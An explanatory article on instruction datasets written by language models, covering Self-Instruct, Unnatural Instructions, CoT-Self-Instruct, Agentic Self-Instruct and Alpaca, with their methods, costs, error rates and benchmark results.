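# Self-Instruct and instruction datasets written by language models

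## Instruction data and why models began to write it

Instruction data is text used to train a language model to act as an assistant. Each item pairs a request, such as a question or an instruction to shorten an article, with the response the model should learn to give. At the start of 2022, this data came mostly from people: paid contractors, volunteers, and researchers who reworked older datasets. Late that year, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, write instructions and answers, and then trained GPT-3 on them. Many developers have since trained models on model-written data, some using text from the model being trained and others using text from a stronger model. Whether this training makes a model as helpful, truthful and safe as training on data from people is an empirical question.

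### From continuing a request to answering it

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Its developer trains it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the web, and at every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nothing in this training marks one passage as a request and the next as the reply, so someone who types a request into a base model gets text that would plausibly follow it on a page.

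OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT, includes a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the completion that OpenAI printed, GPT-3 produced similar requests, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, relativity, and the big bang. This is a plausible continuation, because a list of exercises is a likely place to find the first request, but it doesn't answer the prompt. InstructGPT's reply, which Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes, begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

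In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in French. When asked for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. They chose these prompts to show the contrast. GPT-3 answered another of the prompts, a question about a piece of code, about half the time.

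The trouble seems to lie more in form than in ability. With only a written definition of each task, GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, across 119 research tasks in English; Wang and colleagues found that it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, had given GPT-3 the same definitions plus two worked examples of each task, and it scored 45.0. Two examples are too few to teach much of a task, but they do show what an answer looks like. (A crude rule that copies the answer from one of the examples already gets 28.5, so the right format alone is worth a good deal on this measure.)

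Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, builds the habit of answering into the model, so that nobody has to supply examples each time. The developer collects demonstrations, each made up of an instruction, any input that it needs, and a response, and goes on training the base model until it gives those responses a higher probability. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, writes the loss for one demonstration, the quantity that training tries to make small, essentially as follows:

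$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which consists of the instruction and its input. The response $y$ has $T$ tokens; $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$. Then $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$ is the probability the model gives to the next token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the response so far. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 (with natural logarithms). The loss would be zero if the model gave both tokens a probability of 1.

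The training loss is calculated only on the response. The model reads the prompt as context but is not trained to predict it, so it practices answering requests but not writing them. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by setting the prompt's weight in the loss to zero.

The formula also has no term for truth, so a false sentence in a demonstration enters the sum exactly as a true one does. Jiang points out that SFT has no examples of bad responses to push the model away from. The model therefore learns to imitate whatever the writer of the responses produces, including mistakes.

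InstructGPT had a further stage of training after SFT. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The reply about the moon comes from a model trained with the whole procedure, but SFT alone had already produced much of the improvement over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors liked the full InstructGPT best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt, and plain GPT-3.

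Demonstrations were harder to obtain than computing time. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used only 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a little over a thousandth of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that a model already has from pretraining.

### What people had written by 2022

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Their SFT training set had 12,725 prompts. The contractors wrote 11,295 of these, because at first customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, and the other 1,430 came from customers. The set was less varied than its size suggests, because a contractor would often write one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI then made several demonstrations from it by changing which examples the prompt displayed. The responses to contractor-written prompts were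 short, with a median of 18 tokens, and the data was over 96% English. OpenAI did not publish the dataset.

The public collections started from existing datasets. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) already had hundreds of them for testing models on tasks such as summarisation or question answering. These datasets had inputs and correct outputs, but most lacked an instruction in plain language, which takes little work to add. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) put out an open call, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. For a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a template might read "If [sentence 1] is true, is [sentence 2] also true?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the possible answers. Software fills in the sentences from the dataset, so one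 template yields thousands of demonstrations. The resulting model was T0. The researchers left out programming code and every language except English. FLAN, a collection that Wei, Bosma and colleagues published in 2021, used the same approach with 62 tasks and 620 instructions, which averaged about eight words each.

Super-NaturalInstructions was the most ambitious of these efforts. Its 88 contributors, who were practitioners and students, supplied 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, averaging about 57 words, and usually a few examples of right and wrong answers. Other experts reviewed every submission, typically in four to six rounds over several days, and crowdworkers then checked the English instructions for typos and unclear wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the collection still leans towards English and short responses.

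They also found that performance on unseen tasks kept rising as they added training tasks, up to the 757 they had for English, but that adding more examples of the same task stopped helping at about 64. Progress was therefore limited by the supply of new instructions. A person had to invent each one, and in this project each also took days to review.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from T0's data and, separately, on a million from FLAN. Contractors then compared each version with OpenAI's own SFT model on prompts from customers. The T0 version won 26.8% of its comparisons and the FLAN version 29.8%, though the SFT model was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. The researchers attribute this to research datasets favouring tasks that a program can mark. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted,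 while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

That comparison favored OpenAI because it used prompts from OpenAI's own customers and OpenAI's own contractors as judges. On the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, the ranking reversed. Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had trained on the other tasks in their collection, scored 62.0, against 52.1 for an InstructGPT sixteen times its size. T0 scored only 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of its base model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its training prompts were worded too differently from theirs. Models from this period did best on requests that resembled their training data. Building a general assistant required demonstrations as varied as real users' requests, and the only such set among these belonged to OpenAI.

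In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need for people who are creative enough to think up new tasks for such data and expert enough to solve them. Without guidance, people tend to propose research tasks they already know. A language model can produce thousands of tasks and solutions for only the cost of running it, but anyone using them has to accept some errors.

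### Who writes and who selects

What a model learns from an instruction dataset depends partly on who wrote the instructions, who wrote the responses, and who chose which examples to keep. For the InstructGPT demonstrations, contractors and some customers wrote the instructions, contractors wrote the responses, and researchers removed near-duplicates and prompts with personal details. For T0, volunteers wrote the instructions, and the responses came from existing datasets. When models do some of this work, almost any combination is possible. A person can write a question for a model to answer, or a model can write a question that an existing human text would answer.

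Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Researchers often call this imitation when the teacher belongs to another developer and the student's developers have access only to the teacher's outputs. Jiang, for instance, trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on 70,000 examples from ChatGPT without access to ChatGPT's parameters. In self-training, the same model is both teacher and student, and learns from data that it generated or selected itself.

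Who wrote the responses matters most for this distinction, because the SFT loss is computed only on response tokens. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers to human questions is still learning to imitate ChatGPT. The instructions determine which situations the student is trained to handle.

A model's role in selecting data is easier to overlook than its role in writing it. In the usual scheme, as Jiang describes it, a function $s(x, y)$ scores each pair of prompt and response, and the developer keeps the pairs whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The function may be a simple rule about length or a strong language model that rates quality. In the second case, the strong model shapes the student without writing any of the data. A dataset in which a model writes the responses and a stronger model picks the best is part self-training and part distillation.

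Jiang sorts the methods by how much human labour they need, from human-crafted through semi-automated to fully automated. This is a sensible way to compare labour costs, but it doesn't show where the responses come from. He also says mistakenly that Self-Instruct used ChatGPT. GPT-3 wrote the data and was then trained on it, so the mistake, though small, would make the best-known case of self-training an example of distillation.

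### Measuring the result

ROUGE-L, the overlap score behind the figures of 6.8 and 45.0, compares a response with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the response, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean. For example, if the reference is "Paris is the capital of France", the response "The capital of France is Paris" shares a sequence of four words with it ("the capital of France"), so precision and recall are both 4/6 and the score is 0.67, or 67 on the scale that papers mostly use. The false response "Lyon is the capital of France" shares five words and scores higher, at 83.

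Such accidents partly cancel out over many tasks. Wang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human ratings for several models and found a correlation of 0.998. But they warn that ROUGE-L can mislead on particular tasks, such as correcting grammar, where a model that copies its input unchanged scores well. A request like "write a poem about my cat" has no reference answer worth comparing with.

For open-ended requests, researchers use a judge instead. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Since 2023 the judge has often been another language model, which reads the instruction and one or more responses, then either scores each response or picks the better one. These judges also have biases. One, known as preference leakage, is a tendency to favour models trained on the output of a model related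 to the judge.

The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions. If the judge prefers a model's response on 483 of them, the model has a win rate of 60%. A win rate of 50% means the model is level with the reference, however good or bad the reference is.

None of these numbers establishes whether a model is "aligned", a word the papers use in two senses. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues use it for a model that follows instructions, while Ouyang and colleagues use it for one that is helpful (it does what the user wants), honest (it does not fabricate or mislead) and harmless (it causes no physical, psychological or social harm). Following instructions well can make a model more harmful. When OpenAI's researchers explicitly prompted for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output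 than GPT-3 did.

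## Self-Instruct: GPT-3 trained on tasks it wrote itself

GPT-3 tended to respond to a request with more requests, which made it a poor assistant but a cheap source of new tasks. Wang and colleagues used this tendency to build Self-Instruct. They gave GPT-3 a numbered list of tasks to continue, had it write inputs and answers for the new tasks, used rules to remove the worst results, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest. At OpenAI's prices in December 2022, generating the data cost about $600 and fine-tuning on it cost $338.

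### From a list of tasks to a demonstration

Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks with their labmates at the University of Washington. They did not refer to existing datasets, and they aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model. Each task has an instruction and one instance, which consists of an input (if the task needs one) and the correct output. Twenty-five of the tasks are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small set of labels.

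To get new instructions, a program draws eight from a pool that starts as the seed set. Six are human-written, and two come from GPT-3's earlier output, for variety. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends at "Task 9:". GPT-3 writes the ninth and continues until it ends the list itself, hits the length limit or reaches Task 16, so one prompt can yield up to seven new instructions.

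One of the instructions GPT-3 wrote was "Find out if the given text is in favor of or against abortion". To check whether this is a classification task, the program puts it at the end of a second prompt, after 31 seed instructions that are each labeled yes or no. GPT-3 continues the pattern by labeling the new instruction yes.

That answer determines whether GPT-3 writes the input or the output first. The natural order is input first. GPT-3 is shown worked examples of other tasks, then writes an input for the new instruction, followed by the output. For "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels", it wrote the word "hello" and then "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". With classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. When prompted for examples of detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. Nearly every demonstration would have had the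 same answer, and a student model could have learned to give that answer regardless of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first writes a label, such as "Pro-abortion", and then a text that fits it, such as a sentence about women's right to choose. It is supposed to do the same for every other label. For training, the program restores the usual order, so the instruction and the text form the prompt and the label is the response.

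The instruction must also differ enough from those already in the pool. The program keeps it only if its ROUGE-L score against each of them is below 0.7. This score is twice the length of the longest shared sequence, divided by the combined length of the two texts.

The abortion instruction has 13 words. It shares only "if the" with the eight-word seed instruction "Detect if the Reddit thread contains hate speech", so its score is 4/21, or 0.19. If GPT-3 later proposed the same sentence with "gun control" in place of "abortion", it would score 24/27, or 0.89, and the program would discard it, although the subject is new. "Decide whether the author supports legal abortion" would score 0.2 and pass, although the task is almost the same as the original. The rule keeps the tasks varied only indirectly, by keeping the wording varied.

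Simpler rules remove instructions that are too long or too short, or that contain words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 handled only text. They also remove outputs that repeat the input, duplicate instances, and instances that have the same input but different outputs. The remaining tasks go into the pool and can appear in later prompts. Before training, Wang and colleagues also varied the layout, putting labels such as "Task:" or "Input:" before the parts in only some examples, to keep the model from depending on one format.

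### What GPT-3 wrote

The process left 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them for classification, with 82,439 instances. The instructions average 15.9 words and the outputs 18.9. The instructions are fairly varied, since the 20 most common main verbs, each with its four most common objects, account for only 14% of them.

To check the quality, Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random with one instance each, and one of them marked the sample.

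| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

With a sample of 200, the last figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The marking also looks lenient in places. Wang and colleagues list as fully valid an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end. In one absurd invalid example, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code that returns a variable called salary. In a more plausible one, it responded to a question about buying a car anonymously with bitcoin by writing a fluent paragraph in which the seller signs the buyer's transaction with the seller's own key, which would not work.

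### Two tests against InstructGPT

Wang and colleagues mainly compared their model with text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, because its training was closest to their own model's. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 instances from T0's data and, separately, on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The first test used 100 instances of each of the 119 research tasks on which plain GPT-3 had scored 6.8, again with no worked examples in the prompt.

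| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 is large, but much of it probably comes from GPT-3 learning to stop. ROUGE-L heavily penalizes text that runs on. If the reference answer is one word and a model gives that word followed by fifty others, it scores about 4 out of 100. GPT-3 without this training had scored 45.0 with just two worked examples in the prompt, so the training may have added little ability. The last two rows are better evidence that the generated data holds something new, since it added 2.1 points to a model already trained on 50,000 demonstrations in exactly the style of the test.

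For the second test, some members of the team wrote 252 new instructions of the kind a user might type, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of these writers rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them. They gave an A to a valid and satisfying response, a B to an acceptable one with minor errors, a C to a relevant one with significant errors, and a D to an irrelevant or invalid one. The Self-Instruct model got a C when it was asked for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews and wrote a single question. It got a D when it was asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration and repeated the sentence.

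If ratings of A and B count as success, the Self-Instruct model came within 5% of text-davinci-001 and did much better than the versions of GPT-3 trained on T0's data or Super-NaturalInstructions. OpenAI's newer models, text-davinci-002 and 003, were clearly better. The published ratings come from one of two raters. The other's ratings showed the same trends, and the two agreed well on which responses were acceptable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

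The test somewhat favours Self-Instruct. The same research group wrote the seed tasks and the test, and the test instructions resemble the seeds more than the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions do. The average ROUGE-L between a seed and its closest match is 0.34 for the test instructions and 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. OpenAI had the same advantage when it tested its model on its own customers' prompts. The comparison with T0's data therefore reflects the kind of task in each dataset more than whether people or models wrote the data.

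To test whether the 175 seed tasks were enough on their own, Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on only those tasks. Performance on the 252 instructions rose consistently from the seed-only result as they added generated data, and almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. They plot the seed-only result on a graph but don't give the number. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions, and most of the 52,445 generated instructions made little difference.

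### Fifteen seeds and a trained generator

In the same month, *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method with even less human writing. It used 15 seed examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, in five sets of three. Each prompt shows one set as Examples 1 to 3 and ends at "Example 4". The generator was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so Wang and colleagues regard the project as distillation.

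The generator first writes an instruction, an input and any constraints on the output (for instance, that it must be "True" or "False"), picking each word partly at random to make the tasks more varied. It then writes the output in a separate step, taking the most probable word each time for accuracy. In a small trial, writing everything in one step lowered the student's ROUGE-L from 46.9 to 45.2. The filters remove only incomplete examples, duplicates and copies of the prompt.

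This gave 68,478 examples. The generator then reworded the instructions. For example, a formal order to summarise an article might become a remark about a roommate who wants to know what the article means. The rewordings bring the dataset to 240,670 examples. That is over four times as many instructions as Self-Instruct has, but they cover far fewer than 240,670 distinct tasks.

Honovich and colleagues also checked 200 examples by hand and found 113 correct (56.5%). This is only slightly better than Self-Instruct's 54%, despite the stronger generator, but different people judged the examples and Self-Instruct had stricter filters. In the main experiment, Honovich and colleagues trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, on equal numbers of human-written and generated examples. The test sets were Super-NaturalInstructions, the held-out tasks from T0, a set of difficult tasks called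 BIG-bench Hard (here in its original format), and LMentry, which tests elementary language skills.

| Training data for T5 | Super-Natural&shy;Instructions | T0 tasks | BIG-bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 human-written examples | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| 64,000 generated examples | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| 240,670 examples, with rewordings | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

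Training on the human-written examples, which came from Super-NaturalInstructions, gave better results only on that collection's own test. Rewording helped on every other test, probably because the original 15 seeds all had the same formal style and the student model had learned to rely on it. The generated examples cost an estimated two cents each, compared with at least 50 cents for one written by a person.

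### Wrong answers in the right form

Nearly half of the examples in both datasets contain an error, yet both datasets improved the models trained on them. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples are still in the correct format or partly correct. An example that names the wrong capital still trains the model to answer a question about capitals with only the name of a city. Thousands of examples share this format, but their factual errors differ, so the model may learn the format without learning much of a tendency to make errors.

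Another experiment by Honovich and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated three sets of 2,000 examples, trained T5 on each, and measured ROUGE-L on validation tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, and 44.2 when the original GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote only the outputs. The score fell to 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the outputs as well. GPT-3's outputs often began with the correct answer and then ran on into repetition or tangents, which hurt T5's score more than wrong answers in the right form did.

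Self-Instruct still worked with the original GPT-3 writing every output, probably because the prompts were different. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instruction, the input and the word "Output:", and let it generate text until it stopped on its own. Wang and colleagues put worked examples first, and their software cut off the text at the next "Task:" or after 300 tokens, so GPT-3 didn't have to end the output itself.

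It may also have helped that the errors in Self-Instruct were GPT-3's own, so training taught it few mistakes it would not have made anyway. This can't be the main explanation, because T5 learned just as well from another model's errors. The errors still did harm. When Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, and retrained GPT-3, the new model beat the old one by 10% in the human ratings.

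Only the responses had changed, and they are the only part of a demonstration that enters the loss. GPT-3's tasks had therefore been good enough, and its answers had limited the student's performance. A base model can supply the variety of tasks that people found so hard to provide, and it can teach itself to reply and to stop, but its answers are no better than those it could already give. The extra 10% came from distilling the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI's contractors had helped to train, so some of that gain came indirectly from human work.

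### Reasoning before writing: CoT-Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct had no way to make its tasks difficult. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the generator reason in a "chain of thought" (CoT) before it writes a question. The generator receives two seed questions, analyzes what they have in common and what makes them good, then plans and writes a new question of similar difficulty. If a program can check the answer, such as a number, the generator also solves the question step by step and records the result as the target answer.

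For these questions, Yu and colleagues added a filter called Answer-Consistency. The generator solves each finished question several times from scratch, and the filter keeps the question only if the most common answer matches the target answer. A mismatch suggests that the target is wrong or the question is too hard. The filter kept 2,926 of 5,000 questions.

Yu and colleagues also trained the student differently from Self-Instruct, using a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The student writes 16 attempts at each question, a program checks the final answers against the target, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The generated data contains only questions and short targets, so the student never imitates a solution written by the generator.

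The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, and the generator was Qwen3-4B, the assistant version of the same model. The accuracies below are averages over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% |
| s1k, a curated set and the source of the seeds | 893 | 44.6% |
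| OpenMathReasoning, a public set | 10,000 | 47.5% |
| Self-Instruct, targets written without reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, targets written with reasoning | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct with Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| The same, with more questions | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Better target answers made the biggest difference. Letting the generator reason about the answers to ordinary Self-Instruct questions added 6.8 points, and letting it reason about the questions too added another 3.5. Training on 2,926 filtered questions also gave better results than training on 5,000 unfiltered ones.

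In an appendix, Yu and colleagues had the base model write the target answers. The students then scored 42.2% with Self-Instruct questions and 42.5% with CoT-Self-Instruct questions, compared with 49.5% and 53.4% when Qwen3-4B answered equivalent sets. Yu and colleagues see the same trend in both cases, and CoT-Self-Instruct does have a small lead after filtering, but its advantage before filtering shrank from about four points to 0.3. Good questions help much less if the model answering them is weak, as the rewritten outputs in the original Self-Instruct also suggested.

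Open-ended requests have no target answer to check against, so the generator writes only the instruction. The student, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 64 responses to each instruction, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) scored them. Training then made preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Yu and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard. The average win rate was 46.8% after training on real users' prompts from a collection called WildChat, 47.4% with Self-Instruct prompts and 53.9% with CoT-Self-Instruct prompts.

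After filtering by reward-model scores, the score for human prompts rose to 50.7, passing Self-Instruct at 49.1, while CoT-Self-Instruct still led with 54.7. But CoT-Self-Instruct started from far more human writing than the original Self-Instruct did. Its seeds for this experiment were about 4,000 WildChat prompts, which researchers had already selected for quality.

### The successors of 2026

Researchers were still using Self-Instruct as a baseline in 2026, for example in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026). Some newer methods leave more of the process to the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Self-Alignment Optimization, which needs no human-written prompts. The model invents prompts by playing different personas, answers them, judges its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences.

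*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct successor, Agentic Self-Instruct, in which one model directs several others in a loop. A "challenger" writes a question from a source document and a list of marking criteria to go with it. A weak model and a strong model try to answer the question, and a judge marks their answers. If the question doesn't separate the weak model from the strong one, the directing model sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong, and the challenger tries a different approach.

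The first experiment used computer science papers as sources. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was director, challenger and judge. The strong model was Qwen3.5-397B. The weak model was Qwen3.5-4B, which was also the student and contributed to the data only by attempting the questions. A question passed if the strong model averaged at least 65%, the weak model averaged less than 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds failed because the question was too easy for the weak model.

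With legal documents, by contrast, CoT-Self-Instruct's questions were so hard that the weak model often scored zero on every attempt. GRPO trains a model using differences in score between its attempts, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt scores zero. Here Kulikov and colleagues dropped the fixed thresholds and had the judge decide whether a question was suitable for training. The weak model's average score on the generated questions rose from 16% to 28%.

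They then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on equal numbers of questions from each method. The two computer science tests use held-out questions from the two methods, and PRBench-Legal is an independent benchmark that GPT-5 graded.

| Training data | CoT-Self-Instruct test | Agentic Self-Instruct test | PRBench-Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.377 |
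| Agentic Self-Instruct | 0.774 | 0.632 | 0.441 |

The legal result is more convincing than the computer science one. In the computer science experiment, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, gave the rewards during training and graded the test, so a student could have gained simply by learning to write answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly. On PRBench-Legal, the questions did not come from Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5 did the grading, yet the small student still beat the untrained Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 0.404. On an outside benchmark of mathematics and physics, accuracy rose only slightly, by 1.04 points with the agentic data and 0.67 with the older kind. The comparisons use equal numbers of examples but not equal computing, and several rounds of writing, solving and judging take far more computing than a single prompt.

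Kulikov and colleagues also automated the design of the prompts. Kimi-K2.6 read records of failed attempts and edited the instructions it follows when directing the loop and writing questions. An edit was kept only if it improved results on papers held back for testing. One edit added a rule to the challenger's instructions that a question is too easy if someone could answer it without reading the paper. Over 233 rounds, the share of generated questions that separated the strong model from the weak one rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This share does not directly measure how much a student learns from the questions.

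## Alpaca: training on another model's answers

Self-Instruct's weak point was GPT-3's answers, and Wang and colleagues had already found that text-davinci-003 could write better ones for the same tasks. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University built *Alpaca* by having text-davinci-003 write both the tasks and the answers. They used the resulting 52,000 examples to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had recently released. The team saw only the text that text-davinci-003 returned, so Alpaca is a case of imitation.

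### A cheaper version of Self-Instruct

According to Stanford's project notes, the team kept Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks and simplified most of the later steps. GPT-3 had needed a list of tasks to extend, but text-davinci-003 could follow instructions, so the new prompt described what the tasks should be like. The team later found a slight error in this prompt and advised others to correct it. Each request produced 20 tasks, compared with at most seven in Self-Instruct, which cut the cost significantly. Each task came with one example instead of two or three.

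The team also stopped treating classification tasks separately, which Self-Instruct had needed to do so that one task's examples would not all have the same label. With one example per task, this could happen only across similar tasks, for instance if most questions about the mood of a review had the answer "positive". The notes mention no check for this, but they report a preliminary study in which the new tasks were much more varied than Self-Instruct's.

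About 40% of the tasks have an input. The data cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. The team calls this much cheaper, though Wang and colleagues spent only about $600 on the Self-Instruct data.

Each training example followed a fixed template, which began with a sentence announcing an instruction and asking for a suitable response, followed by headings for the instruction, the input and the response. Tasks without an input used a shorter version. Training made three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 1,200 parameter updates, with a limit of 512 tokens per example. According to Taori and colleagues, this took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100.

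The total of under $600 leaves out what Meta and OpenAI had already spent on their models. A comparison published with LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the pretraining of LLaMA 7B at 82,000 processor-hours, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 processor-hours.

### A draw with the teacher

Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the user-style instructions that Wang and colleagues had written to evaluate Self-Instruct. The five student authors judged pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

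The result surprised the team, but it is imprecise. The test set has 252 instructions, and the count includes only 179 decided comparisons. The other 73 may have been ties, but Taori and colleagues don't say. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly be from 43% to 58%.

The five students who judged the answers had built one of the two models. Blinding guards against favouritism, and it probably worked well here because Alpaca had learned to write like the other model. But the similar style also makes the judges' preferences a weak test. When two answers look alike, a judge has to check their content to find the better one, and nothing in the published account suggests that the students looked up facts.

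LMSYS also argued that good chatbots handle the prompts so easily that people struggle to see a difference between them. That may be overstated, since the Self-Instruct raters had found text-davinci-003 clearly better than text-davinci-001 on the same instructions. Still, every prompt was a single request with no follow-up, and the group that wrote the test had also written Alpaca's seed tasks.

The best reason for caution about the draw is Taori and colleagues' own report that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher, text-davinci-003. If so, judges who checked the facts should have preferred the teacher. The draw is decent evidence that Alpaca's short answers to everyday requests read about as well as the teacher's, but it provides little evidence about whether they were as accurate. Researchers at Berkeley soon tested directly which abilities a student model acquires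 by imitation.

Alpaca's draw with text-davinci-003 suggests only that a model can skip reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is trained on answers from a model that went through it. Alpaca had only supervised fine-tuning, but it learned from text-davinci-003's answers, which RLHF had already improved. A forum post that shared the news, also titled *Alpaca*, went further than this evidence supports and took the draw as a sign that RLHF helps but is not essential.

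*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that the 252 instructions were later reused in AlpacaEval, where they make up nearly a third of its 805, and that text-davinci-003 was the benchmark's reference model.

### Faults in the model and its data

When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Taori and colleagues also showed that the model could write fluent misinformation, and they warned of toxic language and stereotypes. They had not trained it to be safe. Their public demo used a filter from OpenAI to block harmful content and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that lets others detect that Alpaca wrote it. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", but kept the data and code public.

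Other people soon found errors in the data. On 21 March 2023, Gene Ruebsamen, an engineer, started a project to correct them. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a directory of open-source software, lists changes to the project as late as March 2026.

Many of the examples are good. In one from *alpaca cleaned*, a corrected copy of the dataset, the task is to check the sentence "He finnished his meal and left the resturant". The response is the corrected sentence, with a note that the original had two spelling errors.

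One faulty record in the original dataset contains a request for a graphic or logo that represents the word "courage". A text model can't draw, and the recorded response is "No Output". Self-Instruct had a word filter to remove requests of this kind. Another record contains a request for the area of a 4 cm by 5 cm rectangle, with an empty response. Some records have "No input" in the input field, so the training program would have used the longer template and presented those words to the model as context. The people who cleaned the data estimate that about 80% of the maths problems had wrong answers.

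Another remedy was to remove examples. According to *Evolution without Large Models* (2025), AlpaGasus, another dataset from 2023, consists of the 9,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT scored highest. The 2025 paper still used the original Alpaca data as a baseline.

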